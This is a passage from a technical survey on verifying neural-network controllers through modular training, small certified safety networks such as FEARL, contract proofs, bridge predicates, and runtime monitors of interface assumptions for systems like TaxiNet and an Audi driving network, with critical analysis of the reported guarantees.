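The same arithmetic can make the assembled classifier wrong even when each component is right about its own class. Suppose the right answer is A. The component for A gives A a score of 3 and the best other class 2, so it correctly answers "A". The component for B gives B a score of 4 and the best other class 5, so it correctly answers "not B". The assembled classifier compares only the 3 and the 4, and picks B. This can happen because nothing required the components' scores to be on the same scale. A contract for such a component would have to cover the score as well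 as the yes-or-no answer.

This also makes it doubtful that the components would help a verifier much. To prove local robustness for class A, the verifier has to show that A's score stays above every other score, but checking each component separately gives only a range for each score. If A's score runs from 2 to 5 and B's from 1 to 3, the ranges overlap and the proof fails, even if A is ahead of B for every single input. The verifier could track how the scores move together by analysing both components at once, but two halves of a network may have as many undecided units as the whole.

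Lee and colleagues write in their introduction that decomposition makes verification scale much better, but so far this is a hypothesis. They report no verification experiment, and they list the connection with verification as a next step in their conclusion.

### Training a network to have modules

Since ordinary training rarely yields separable parts, several groups have changed the training. Filan and colleagues add a penalty for high normalised cuts. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, place the neurons on a plane and penalise each connection by its length times the absolute value of its weight, so that neurons that work together end up close together. They also periodically swap two neurons in a layer if this shortens the connections. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, adapt this method to *reinforcement learning*,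 in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. Ngo and colleagues shape which neurons respond to which class, without penalising the connections.

| Method | Effect on performance | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the normalised cut, with pruning (Filan and colleagues) | Accuracy on small images of digits 89.6%, against 93.4% with pruning alone | – |
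| Penalty on connection length (Liu and colleagues) | Accuracy on digits 98.0%, against 98.5% | – |
| Connection length in reinforcement learning (Soligo and colleagues) | Returns down by 0.8%, 11.4% and 12.5% in three games | 17% |
| Activation-driven training (Ngo and colleagues) | Average accuracy 83.7%, against 83.9% | 33% |

Researchers can thus make networks more modular without losing much accuracy. Filan and colleagues did so by weakening the connections between randomly chosen groups of neurons before training. In pruned networks trained on digits, this cut the share of connection strength that crosses between clusters from 74 to 48 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy, but it had much less effect on convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. None of the four groups ran a verifier on a module, so the benefit for safety remains untested.

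In one example, Liu and colleagues trained a network with four inputs to compute two formulas, each depending on only two of the inputs. The penalty split the network into two parallel modules with no visible connections between them. Testing every combination of ten values per input would take 10,000 tests for the whole network, but only 100 for each module.

Another of Liu and colleagues' networks shows that modules can be wired separately without doing separate jobs. The network learned to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, and it formed three parallel modules. It was always right with all three, but removing one cut its accuracy to between 15 and 34 per cent, depending on which was removed. The modules apparently work by something like a vote, so a contract for a single module could hardly be stated in terms of the right answer.

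### Modules for moving through a grid

Soligo and colleagues did the most to find out what their modules do. Their networks have two hidden layers of 32 neurons and steer an agent through a small grid, with moving obstacles in two of the games and a choice of keys in the third. The researchers train each network with the length penalty, delete the weakest connections, and train it briefly without the penalty. They then identify the modules with a modified version of a standard community-finding algorithm. The resulting networks have at least about 90 per cent fewer parameters than ordinarily trained ones, which should itself make them easier to verify.

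Each module controlled movement along one axis. To confirm this, Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50 and watched the agent over 10,000 episodes. In one network, this removed 95 per cent of the up and down moves. The modules were less distinct under a weaker penalty. Disabling one removed 91 per cent of the up and down moves, but disabling the other removed only 42 per cent of the left and right moves.

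With a strong penalty, the modules in the obstacle games became completely independent. They also came to rely more on the position of the goal and less on the positions of the obstacles, which is worrying if the aim is safety. This is probably because the safety property doesn't divide along the axes as the network does. Whether a step to the left hits an obstacle depends on the obstacle's row as well as its column, but an independent left-right module uses only columns. It can avoid every collision only by never stepping left when any obstacle is one column to the left, even if that obstacle is in a different row.

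In the game with keys, both modules kept using the input that specifies which key to fetch, however strong the penalty, because the task can't be done without it. This is less of a problem, because a shared input appears in both contracts.

Soligo and colleagues suggest that engineers could verify such modules in isolation, but their tests are interventions on samples. The simpler wiring did make inspection easier. A network trained to play the video game Pong kept strong connections to the opponent's position, which revealed that it was relying on the opponent to follow the ball. When they retrained it without that input, it performed almost as well.

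### Small modules with large early layers

Ngo and colleagues train image classifiers with three extra goals. Inputs from the same class should activate similar sets of neurons, inputs from different classes should activate different sets, and each input should activate few neurons. After training, they define the module for a class as the neurons that respond to at least 90 per cent of that class's training images.

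For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the average module has only 2.7 per cent of the network's weights, and two modules share 1.4 per cent of the weights, about half of each module. But for ResNet18 on two sets of a hundred classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average module has 98 or 99 per cent of the weights. Accuracy barely changed there, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't show that the training has produced modules.

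Even the 2.7 per cent figure overstates how much easier a module would be to verify. Pairs of VGG16 modules share over 99 per cent of the weights in the first three convolutional layers and less than 0.15 per cent in the last three. The early layers detect edges and textures, which are used to recognise every class. They have few weights because they apply the same small filters across the image, but on CIFAR-10 images the first three contain more than half of VGG16's ReLUs. A verifier that splits on undecided ReLUs would therefore have to analyse most of the early network again for every module, unless someone first proved a contract for the shared layers.

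## Built systems: confining safety decisions to a small network

Engineers who design a system from scratch can give the safety decisions to a small separate network with its own inputs and leave everything else to a large one. They then don't have to look for a module inside a trained network. Robots are a natural place to try this because their newest controllers use *foundation models*, large networks trained on broad collections of text and images and then adapted to many tasks. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that many verifiers still handle only shallow or moderately deep networks with units such as ReLUs.

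*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes a design of this kind called FEARL. A large module, C, reads camera images and an instruction such as "Move to the red circle labeled 0", and condenses them into a *context vector* of 12 to 128 numbers. A small module, S, has two layers of 32 units. It reads the context vector and the readings from a few safety sensors, such as distances to nearby obstacles, and chooses the robot's next action. C can influence the robot only through the context vector.

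### Why nobody has to trust the large model

Each safety rule in FEARL has the form

if s ∈ R, then S(s, z) is not an unsafe action, for every z in [−1, 1]^k,

where s stands for the sensor readings, R is a set of dangerous readings and z is the context vector of k numbers. One rule for an indoor robot concerns the three leftmost of its 11 distance readings. If all three are at most 0.2 metres, S must not turn left or drive forward.

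As a contract, this assumes only that every number in z lies between −1 and 1. The design guarantees this because C's last step passes each number through tanh, whose outputs always fall in that range. The rule still holds if C misreads the image, detects an object that isn't there, or is replaced with another model, because the proof covers every vector that C could send. CoVeNN has to search for interface ranges and prove them, but neither step is needed here.

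The drawback is that S must obey the rules even for context vectors that C never produces. The context also adds inputs to S, which has only 64 hidden units but up to 131 inputs. The number of inputs affects how hard S is to verify with a method that divides up the input ranges.

### How the certificate works

FEARL uses an extended version of ε-ProVe, a method for finding the safe parts of a network's input space. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. ε-ProVe draws random points from a box of inputs. It certifies the box as safe if the network obeys the rules at every point, and marks it unsafe if the network breaks them at every point. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tests each half, down to some smallest size.

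Suppose that more than a share r of a box is unsafe. Each random point then misses the unsafe part with probability below 1 − r, so n points all miss it with probability below

(1 − r)^n.

FEARL's simulated tasks use 3,500 points per box and r = 0.5 per cent, which gives about a 1 in 40 million chance of a mistake for each box. The chance needs to be this small because the method may certify thousands of boxes, and the chances add up. For 4,000 boxes the total is about 1 in 10,000, in line with the 99.99 per cent confidence that Corsi and colleagues state.

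At run time, the robot looks up whether its current sensor readings and context vector lie in a certified box. If they do, it carries out S's action unchecked. Otherwise, a fallback called a *shield* checks the action against the rules and replaces it if it is unsafe.

Corsi and colleagues tested four versions in simulation. The first, the Playground, moves a disc around a flat arena towards a coloured goal. Two others steer a wheeled robot indoors. One uses a custom-built C, and the other uses SmolVLA, an off-the-shelf *vision-language-action model*, which turns images and instructions into robot actions. The fourth guides a four-legged robot to a target outdoors.

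| Task | Inputs to S (sensors + context) | Certified volume | Time to certify | Violations without and with shield | Success without and with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 2 + 64 | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom | 11 + 12 | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 1.3%, 0% | 73.1%, 71.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 11 + 16 | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 2.7%, 0% | 80.1%, 68.2% | 1.13% |
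| Outdoor | 3 + 128 | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 1.6%, 0% | 89.6%, 87.2% | 0.74% |

A robot can learn useful behaviour even though all its actions pass through a tiny network. A method that could not handle C can analyse S within an hour. Corsi and colleagues call the success rates competitive, but they give no results for an undivided controller for comparison.

### A statistical certificate

Corsi and colleagues have only a high-confidence estimate that at most 0.5 per cent of the certified volume breaks the rules, although they describe the certified boxes as "provably safe". The shield can't correct any violations in these boxes because it is switched off inside them.

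Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) described an earlier, stricter version of the method in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They called sampling "not enough to guarantee absolute correctness", so in one of their two test environments they followed it with Marabou, an exact verifier, and reclassified any box in which it found a counterexample. FEARL omits this exact check, which took about two hours per network, compared with four to eight minutes for sampling.

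The strength of the certificate also depends on which volume the percentages refer to. Corsi and colleagues define the input domain as every combination of sensor readings and context values. For the indoor robot, each rule applies only when two or three neighbouring readings are all at most 0.2 metres, out of a possible 3 metres. Together the five rules apply to just under 1 per cent of possible readings. If the percentages refer to the whole domain, an allowance of 0.5 per cent is about half the size of the region where S can break a rule. The certificate is much stronger if they refer only to the regions where a rule applies, which is how Marzari and colleagues set up their problem.

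Volume also says little about how often a robot meets an input. FEARL's safety theorem bounds the rate of violations by

ρ × d × V,

where ρ is the 0.5 per cent allowance, V is the certified share of the domain, and d is the density of the robot's visits where they are most concentrated, with 1 meaning that it visits all inputs equally. For the custom indoor robot, d = 1 would give a bound of 0.4 per cent. But this robot's S has 23 inputs. If they were spread evenly over only half the range of each, d would be 2^23, or about 8 million, and the bound would be far above 100 per cent. The true rate may still be very low, but the theorem can't show it.

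The same problem affects the claim that a large certified volume keeps the shield from disrupting the robot's work. The SmolVLA version has a larger certified volume than the custom one, yet the shield lowered its success rate by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the custom version. The shield replaced only 1.13 per cent of actions, but an episode can last 500 steps, and a few replaced actions may be enough to send a robot off course. Another of FEARL's theorems limits the loss to the number of steps times d times the uncertified volume times the highest possible return. Even with d = 1, that limit is 500 × 0.088 = 44 times the highest possible return.

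### No violations in tests

With the shield on, the robots broke no rules in 100 test episodes per policy. By the exact calculation used earlier, this result shows with 99 per cent confidence only that the true violation rate is below 4.5 per cent. The published rates are averages over three training runs. If each run had its own 100 episodes, the limit would be 1.5 per cent, which is about the violation rate of two of the policies without a shield.

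The 2024 study by Corsi and colleagues shows that a network can pass random trials and still be unsafe. They trained more than 250 networks to steer an agent around a simple two-dimensional world and picked the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but an exact verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. Their collision rates without a shield turned out to be 0.2 to 0.6 per cent.

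The FEARL team also moved an indoor policy to a real wheeled robot, without retraining it, in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its goal 11 times and never collided. Without the shield, it also reached its goal 11 times but collided in 5 of 18 runs (27.8 per cent). If the shield made no difference, all five collisions would fall in the unshielded runs only about 2 per cent of the time, so the shield probably helped. But with only 18 shielded runs, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 23 per cent, at 99 per cent confidence.

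This robot also had a weaker certificate, covering 77.1 per cent of the domain and based on only 100 points per box. Corsi and colleagues still state an allowance of 0.5 per cent, at 97.6 per cent confidence. That confidence is too high for a single box, because if 0.5 per cent of the box were unsafe, 100 random points would all miss the unsafe part about 61 per cent of the time. The figure could hold as an average over many boxes, but they don't derive it.

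### What the sensors have to get right

The safety argument no longer depends on C, but it still depends on the sensors. Corsi and colleagues' guarantee holds only if they are properly calibrated. The real robot has a laser scanner with 1,080 beams, which software reduces to the 11 distances that S takes as input by averaging over neighbouring beams and the last few scans. If a direction gives no valid reading, the software enters 3 metres, the largest distance allowed. S then treats the lost reading as open space, so an obstacle that returns no usable signal may trigger no rule.

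On the other hand, S doesn't depend on sensors that matter only for the task. In one run, the tracking system reported the wrong position for the robot. The robot lost its way, but it kept avoiding obstacles.

The design also doesn't cover hazards that the safety sensors can't measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a rule that a robot should not put a glass cup down near the edge of a table. Recognising the cup and the edge requires the large model, so the safety argument for this rule would have to include that model again, as it does in any system whose perception network cannot be bypassed.

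### What verification adds to the shield

FEARL's rules are simple conditions on sensor readings and a choice of three or four actions. A few lines of ordinary code, called a shield, could enforce them by checking every action, without any analysis of S. Corsi and colleagues argue that a shield alone doesn't show before deployment how much of the work the network can do safely by itself. They add that checking every step can be slow, especially when actions are continuous and there are many constraints.

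The 2024 study measured how much a shield with 1,000 rules slowed the agent. In the two-dimensional world, running the shield at every step made the agent 31 to 40 times slower than having no shield. Switching it off in the verified regions reduced the slowdown to 13 to 22 times. On a robot navigation task, the slowdown fell from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times, although Corsi and colleagues skipped the exact check there. So the certificate mainly saves time and shows where the shield might intervene. I expect most engineers would leave the shield on when its rules are as quick to check as FEARL's.

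### Do the rules add up to safety?

In the Playground, the rules are enough to keep the disc inside the arena's edges. Let x be the disc's horizontal position, from 0 to 1. Each move changes x by about 0.01, and one rule forbids moving right once x is 0.9 or more. From below 0.9, a move can reach at most about 0.91, and from 0.9 upwards x can't increase. The disc has a radius of about 0.04, so it never crosses the right-hand edge. The same argument works for the other three edges. No rule covers the obstacles inside the arena, so a robot that obeys every rule may still crash.

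The outdoor rules do not guarantee that the robot stays in the permitted area. Within 2 metres of an edge, they forbid walking forward only if the robot is facing within 45 degrees of straight towards that edge. Away from the corners, a robot facing 50 degrees from straight towards the edge can walk out of the area without breaking a rule.

The indoor rules can leave the robot with no action that the shield permits. Suppose the robot faces a flat wall 20 centimetres away. The rules forbid driving forward only if the middle three readings are all at most 20 centimetres. Two of those readings come from slanted beams and are 21 centimetres, so the robot may take another step of 6 centimetres. At 14 centimetres from the wall, the rules forbid turning left, turning right and driving forward, which are the robot's only actions. The rules can also miss obstacles, since a table leg that only one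 beam hits triggers none of them.

None of this contradicts the certificate, which is about S and the rules. Showing that a robot stays safe also requires a proof that obeying the rules is enough, and that proof needs a model of how actions change the world.

### Vehicle: a contract and a theorem

Daggitt and colleagues' car proof, described earlier, has this second step. It shows that any controller satisfying the network's contract keeps the car on the road. Daggitt and colleagues applied the same method to a device that gives a patient repeated doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic. A network reads the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, then chooses the next dose. The concentration must never exceed a limit, C_safe. The contract for the network N is

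c + peak(N(x)) ≤ C_safe,

where x stands for the five inputs, c is the current concentration, and peak(D) is the highest concentration that a dose D would produce by itself. If the limit is 10 and the current concentration is 7, the network may choose only a dose that peaks at 3 or less.

The safety proof goes from one dose to the next. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit up to the moment of a new dose. The device always waits at least until a dose has peaked before giving another, so what remains of the earlier doses can only decline. From then on, the earlier doses contribute at most c, and the new dose contributes at most its peak. By the contract, the total stays within the limit until the next dose. The same argument applies to each later dose, so the patient is safe after any number of doses.

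The formula for the peak contains exponentials, which Marabou doesn't support, so the contract replaces them with slightly conservative constants. Rocq, a theorem prover, then proves that these constants bound the exact values. Daggitt and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units to satisfy the contract, and Marabou verified it. The rest of the proof takes about 1,200 lines of Rocq.

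Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou or in Vehicle could make the final theorem wrong, and Rocq would not detect it. Daggitt and colleagues hope to solve this problem with verifiers that produce proofs a theorem prover can check. The patient model is also simple. It treats the body as a single volume of blood and gives the network the exact concentration, without the measurement error that the car proof allows for.

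### Bridge predicates: finding the contract automatically

In both of these examples, people worked out the network's contract by hand. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, automate this step for systems that move in discrete steps. They start from an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that contains every starting state, contains only safe states, and can't be left in a single step. A system with such a set is safe forever. The last condition is the hard one to check, because it involves both the network and its surroundings. Zhou and Tripakis split it in two with a statement they call a *bridge predicate*:

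- if the state is in the invariant and the network chooses an action, the bridge holds;
- if the bridge holds and the surroundings respond to the action, the next state is in the invariant.

A neural network verifier can handle the first part and a general-purpose logic solver the second.

The bridge has to mention the state as well as the action. For example, suppose a counter should run from 0 to 3 and start again. The network outputs −1 to add one and 1 to reset, and correctly resets only at 3. The strongest true statement about its output alone is "the output is −1 or 1". This allows an output of −1 at 3, which would take the counter to 4, so the second part fails. The bridge "−1 at 0, 1 and 2, and 1 at 3" works. Using separate ranges to describe the values inside a network loses the same kind of information.

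To build a bridge, the algorithm treats the invariant as one box of states and uses the verifier to bound the network's outputs over that box. If the logic solver can show that every output within those bounds leads back into the invariant, the algorithm stops. If not, it splits the box at its midpoints and repeats the process on the pieces. The finished bridge is a list of boxes, each with a range of outputs.

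Zhou and Tripakis tested this on networks that steer a point through a two-dimensional maze. When given the whole condition, the logic solver took between 40 seconds and 50 minutes for the smaller networks, and always exceeded the one-hour limit for networks with two layers of 64 units or more. The split version took at most about five seconds, even with two layers of 1,024 units. In one case it showed that the proposed set was not an invariant.

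Part of this speed-up comes from using a tool suited to the network, since a general logic solver is a weak baseline. The maze has only two state variables, and the algorithm could in principle split boxes forever. Someone also has to propose the invariant, which is often the hardest part of such a proof.

### One controller for each subtask

Ivanov and colleagues' simulated car can safely follow any track made of five kinds of segment. One network controls the car on straights and 90-degree turns, and another controls it on 120-degree turns. A further set of networks, the *mode predictor*, uses 21 laser distance measurements to select the controller.

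Each type of segment has an entry region and an exit region. The proof for a segment shows that a car starting anywhere in the entry region reaches the exit region without touching a wall. Joining these proofs requires showing that every exit region lies inside the entry region of every segment that could come next. These regions have to be small. On a track 1.5 metres wide, the car must enter between about 0.75 and 0.83 metres from the left wall and point within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead.

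Ivanov and colleagues' proof for each segment covers the mode predictor and every controller it might select, because the predictor can be wrong. From a distance, a sharp turn can look like a straight, and the car may briefly use the wrong controller. The method shortens the stretch of driving that each proof covers, but it doesn't reduce the set of networks involved.

Dividing the task also helped with training. Single networks with up to 256 units per layer never completed a lap of the test track, whereas the separate controllers, with 64 units per layer, learned quickly. Verification took much longer. Ivanov and colleagues split each of the four turns into 1,000 cases, which took an average of 6 to 12 hours each, or about 36,500 hours of computing in total. About 5 per cent of this time went on the networks. Most of the rest went on calculating the car's motion and working out which wall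 each laser beam might hit, so even a much smaller network would hardly have shortened the proof.

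## Case studies: testing and monitoring interface assumptions

In FEARL, a tanh limits every number the large module sends, so the safety check can be done without analyzing what that module does. Networks not designed for verification rarely have such a limit. To check only the later part of such a network, engineers must state which values the earlier part can send. They can prove a range for each value, as CoVeNN does, or record the values that occur on real data and watch for others during operation.

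### Ranges recorded on a motorway

Cheng and colleagues recorded values in this way for the Audi network that suggests where a car should head next. The network is a standby for a conventional system that finds objects and lane markings. Such networks can have millions of neurons, so the researchers left the early layers out of the proof. They ran the training images through the network and recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron in a late layer. The images came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes. If a neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof assumes that they always stay within that range. An exact verifier can then check the remaining layers for every combination of values within the ranges.

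A proved range needs no monitor, because no image can produce a value outside it. But it has to cover every possible arrangement of pixels, including random noise. Cheng and colleagues report that verification using proved ranges always produced counterexamples, which experts rejected because the images looked nothing like a road. Recorded ranges can exclude such images, but they may also exclude some real ones. If a new stretch of road gives the neuron a value outside its recorded range, such as 0.7, the proof doesn't cover that image. A runtime monitor therefore raises a warning whenever a value falls outside its range.

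Under these assumptions, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on such a road, and they suspect that the network itself is the cause. They don't report how often the monitor would raise a warning on a different road.

Separate ranges were often too loose for a proof, for the same reason as in the earlier absolute-value network. Suppose two neurons each range from 0 to 1, and the network steers left by 5 times the second value minus 5 times the first. The ranges alone allow a leftward shift of up to 5. If the second value never exceeded the first by more than 0.1 in the training data, adding that constraint lowers the limit to 0.5. Cheng and colleagues recorded such differences for neighbouring neurons in the layer. A layer of 100 neurons has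 only 99 neighbouring pairs, out of 4,950 pairs in all, so the monitor can check the differences quickly too.

### A detector for bends

The proof also depends on the small network that detects right-hand bends. The verifier searches the recorded ranges for values at which this network detects a bend and the main network produces an unsafe output, so the proof does not cover bends that the detector misses.

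Cheng and colleagues use γ for the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the detector misses it. If 10 per cent of images show such a bend and the detector misses one bend in twenty, γ is 0.5 per cent. They claim that the safety property holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the main network behaved safely on any bends the detector missed in training. In this example the guarantee would hold for 99.5 per cent of images but only 95 per cent of bends. Someone has to estimate γ from labelled images, so the proof relies partly on testing.

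For some properties, Cheng and colleagues could not build a useful detector. One trained to recognise traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They attribute this to the network discarding information it doesn't need as it reduces an image to a waypoint. If the late layers hold no information about a neighbouring car, the suggested waypoint can't depend on that car. The researchers could not prove safety in this case, but they suggest searching for an image for which the network produces an unsafe waypoint.

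*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calls stating properties in terms of a network's internal values an open challenge. It proposes defining simple conditions, such as "the gripper is holding an object", on the network's internal description of a scene. A monitor can then combine these conditions into rules about time, such as that the gripper must not drop an object before reaching the deposit box.

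### TaxiNet and the weakest assumption

Another approach is to start by working out which outputs the rest of the system could tolerate. Researchers did this for TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

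In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues compute the *weakest assumption* for this system, which is the most permissive condition on the network's outputs that still keeps the aircraft within both limits. Any network that meets this condition is safe in this system, however often its estimates are wrong.

A program computes the weakest assumption from a simple model of the controller and the aircraft, with three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings (left, straight and right). The model leaves out TaxiNet, the camera and the weather, and allows any sequence of estimates. The program removes every sequence that would take the aircraft past a limit, and the remaining sequences make up the weakest assumption.

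For example, the aircraft may start in the centre of the taxiway, pointing straight ahead. If a wrong estimate makes the controller turn right, the aircraft moves to the right side and points right. From there, another right turn would take it past 35 degrees, and going straight would take it off the taxiway. The next estimate must therefore make the controller turn left.

This gives a condition that one can put in plain words. When the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and points more than about 12 degrees to the right, TaxiNet must report one of these:

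- near the centre and pointing right;
- on the right and pointing straight ahead;
- on the right and pointing right.

Only the last is correct, but all of them make the controller turn left. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using such conditions as a test or training target that is less strict than full accuracy.

The method works on finer models. When the model had 101 positions instead of three, the network had 303 possible outputs, and the program took 82 seconds to find the weakest assumption.

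Completing the argument would require proving that TaxiNet always meets the condition. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible, so they turn the assumption into a monitor that stops the system when an estimate violates it. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so they compute a version of the assumption that uses only estimates. For the model with three positions, this version has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. In effect, the monitor computes each command from the estimate and each new position from the command.

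That makes the monitor safe against any error in perception, including errors caused by fog or an attacker, but not against errors in the model of how the aircraft moves. If a gust turned the aircraft further than the model allows, the monitor would have the wrong position from then on.

The monitor may also stop the aircraft often. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the chance of a stop approaches 100 per cent as the run gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. Their reported error rates imply that the monitor stops the aircraft by the second estimate in about 8 per cent of runs. In the model, each stop prevents a command that would have taken the aircraft past a limit, so none is a false alarm.

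### Error rates instead of worst cases

The weakest assumption is that TaxiNet can make any mistake at any time. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues instead used its measured error rates, which they got by running it on 11,108 labelled images and counting each kind of mistake. The aircraft pointed straight ahead in 7,035 images, and TaxiNet reported that it pointed left in 2,139 of them. The analysis therefore gives this mistake a probability of 30.4 per cent when the aircraft points straight ahead. A *probabilistic model checker* then computes how likely the aircraft is to pass a limit by adding up the probabilities of all possible sequences of events.

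They also added a guard that rejects suspicious images. When it rejects one, the system takes another. The guard's rules come from Prophecy, the tool that looks for patterns in neuron values. Each rule sets limits on values near the end of the network. One rule with eight limits matched 755 of 5,554 images, and TaxiNet's estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees on all of them. The guard passed 82.1 per cent of the 11,108 images.

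Păsăreanu and colleagues show their results as curves. For an aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead, their published model implies these probabilities over the first three commands:

| Event | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Aircraft turns more than 35 degrees | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The guard roughly halves the risk. The absolute figures are less informative because they depend heavily on how finely the model divides the taxiway. This five-position model implies that the aircraft passes a limit within two commands in about 1 per cent of runs. The three-position model, with the same error rates for heading, gives about 8 per cent.

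The analysis also assumes that the images are independent samples of what the aircraft will meet, and that conditions don't change. In the model, a mistake on one image doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. On a real taxiway, a skid mark that hides the line in one image will probably hide it in the next, and it takes several similar mistakes in a row to steer an aircraft off the edge. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but the intervals don't correct for dependence between images. They were also slow to compute, and the researchers could not get past the first three commands within two hours.

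### Combining confidence in several assumptions

Most safety arguments depend on several assumptions at once. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, list six for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline:

- The vehicle is in a state for which verification succeeded.
- It moves as the model predicts.
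- Its estimates of the distance to obstacles have a limited error.
- So do its estimates of the pipeline's distance and direction.
- It misses no obstacles.
- It reports no obstacles that aren't there.

The six assumptions don't all matter at the same time, so a monitor that always required all of them would raise unnecessary alarms. While the vehicle reports no obstacle, the assumptions about errors in obstacle distance and false reports don't apply, leaving four. While it reports one, the assumption about missed obstacles doesn't apply, leaving five. (The last two assumptions are the wrong way round in the paper's printed formula.)

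Nobody can observe directly whether these assumptions hold, so each monitor reports a *confidence*, an estimate of the probability that its assumption holds. Suppose that four assumptions must all hold and that each has a confidence of 0.95. If they are independent, all four hold with probability

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

As with the failure rates of parts, dependence changes the result, which here can be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95. Multiplying is therefore slightly too optimistic at worst, and it is too pessimistic when failures share a cause.

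With backup equipment, a shared cause has the opposite effect. Suppose a vehicle has two sonars but needs only one, and each works 95 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both will fail at once 0.25 per cent of the time. If murky water causes all the failures and affects both sonars, they will fail together 5 per cent of the time, which is twenty times as often. Murky water can also make a single obstacle detector miss an obstacle, report a false one and misjudge a distance, so Ruchkin and colleagues propose to monitor all the assumptions about a given component together.

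In a fuller study, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) tested several ways to combine two monitors' confidences. They used a simulated car with a weak engine that has to gather speed to climb a hill, and a simulated underwater vehicle whose fin sometimes gets stuck. In each, one monitor judged whether the system was in a state covered by the proof, and the other judged whether it moved as the model predicted.

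The scores below give the chance that a monitor's confidence is higher at a random moment with a safe outcome than at a random moment with an unsafe one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Monitor | Car on the hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Motion only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Weighted average of both | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian method using joint data | 0.76 | 0.92 |

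Averaging is a poor way to judge whether two assumptions both hold. If one monitor outputs 1 and the other 0, the average is about a half, although the assumptions can't both be true. The Bayesian method is trained on records in which both monitors ran together, so it can account for dependence between them. It did much better than the product on the underwater vehicle and slightly worse on the car. With this method, engineers can no longer develop and tune each monitor separately.

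The study also gives an error bound for the product. If e₁ and e₂ are the largest errors of the two monitors, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their confidences, the average error of the product is, for small e₁ and e₂, at most

σ₁σ₂ + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂.

With errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.3, the bound is about 0.19. So even two accurate monitors may give a combined confidence with only a loose guarantee. The bound also holds only if the assumptions are independent given the combined confidence.

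### False alarms and missed violations

A broken assumption doesn't always lead to an accident, so even a perfect monitor of assumptions can raise false alarms. In the experiments by Ruchkin and colleagues, the car still reached the top in time in 18 per cent of cases where an assumption failed, and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6 per cent.

Another problem with range monitors is that they can flag ordinary images, because they check many values at once. Suppose a monitor allows each neuron three standard deviations on either side of its average, and 99.7 per cent of a neuron's values fall within that range. With 100 independent neurons, about 26 per cent of ordinary images would have at least one value outside its range.

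*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes two remedies. Engineers can widen the ranges a little, or let the monitor ignore a few values outside them. Widening is compatible with a proof if the verifier uses the wider ranges too, though the property may then be harder to prove. Ignoring a few values is riskier, because a proof that assumes every value is in range doesn't apply to an image that produces two values outside the ranges, even if the monitor raises no alarm.

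Monitors also miss violations. If two neurons take values near (0, 0) on some images and near (1, 1) on others, a monitor that checks each neuron's range separately also accepts (0, 1), which may never occur on a normal road. Some researchers therefore group the training data into clusters and record ranges for each cluster. Clustering doesn't help when an unusual image produces ordinary values, as the doctored stop sign might.

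TaxiNet's guard shows both kinds of error. TaxiNet put the aircraft's heading in the wrong class on 3,333 images, and the guard accepted 2,190 of them. Of the 1,983 images the guard rejected, 840 had the right heading class. Some of those 840 rejections may still have been justified, because the guard also checks for errors in position and smaller errors in heading.

A network's own confidence is not a reliable guide either. The 2023 tutorial describes a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. When shown 10,000 pictures of clothing, it classified about 4,000 of them as digits with at least 95 per cent confidence.

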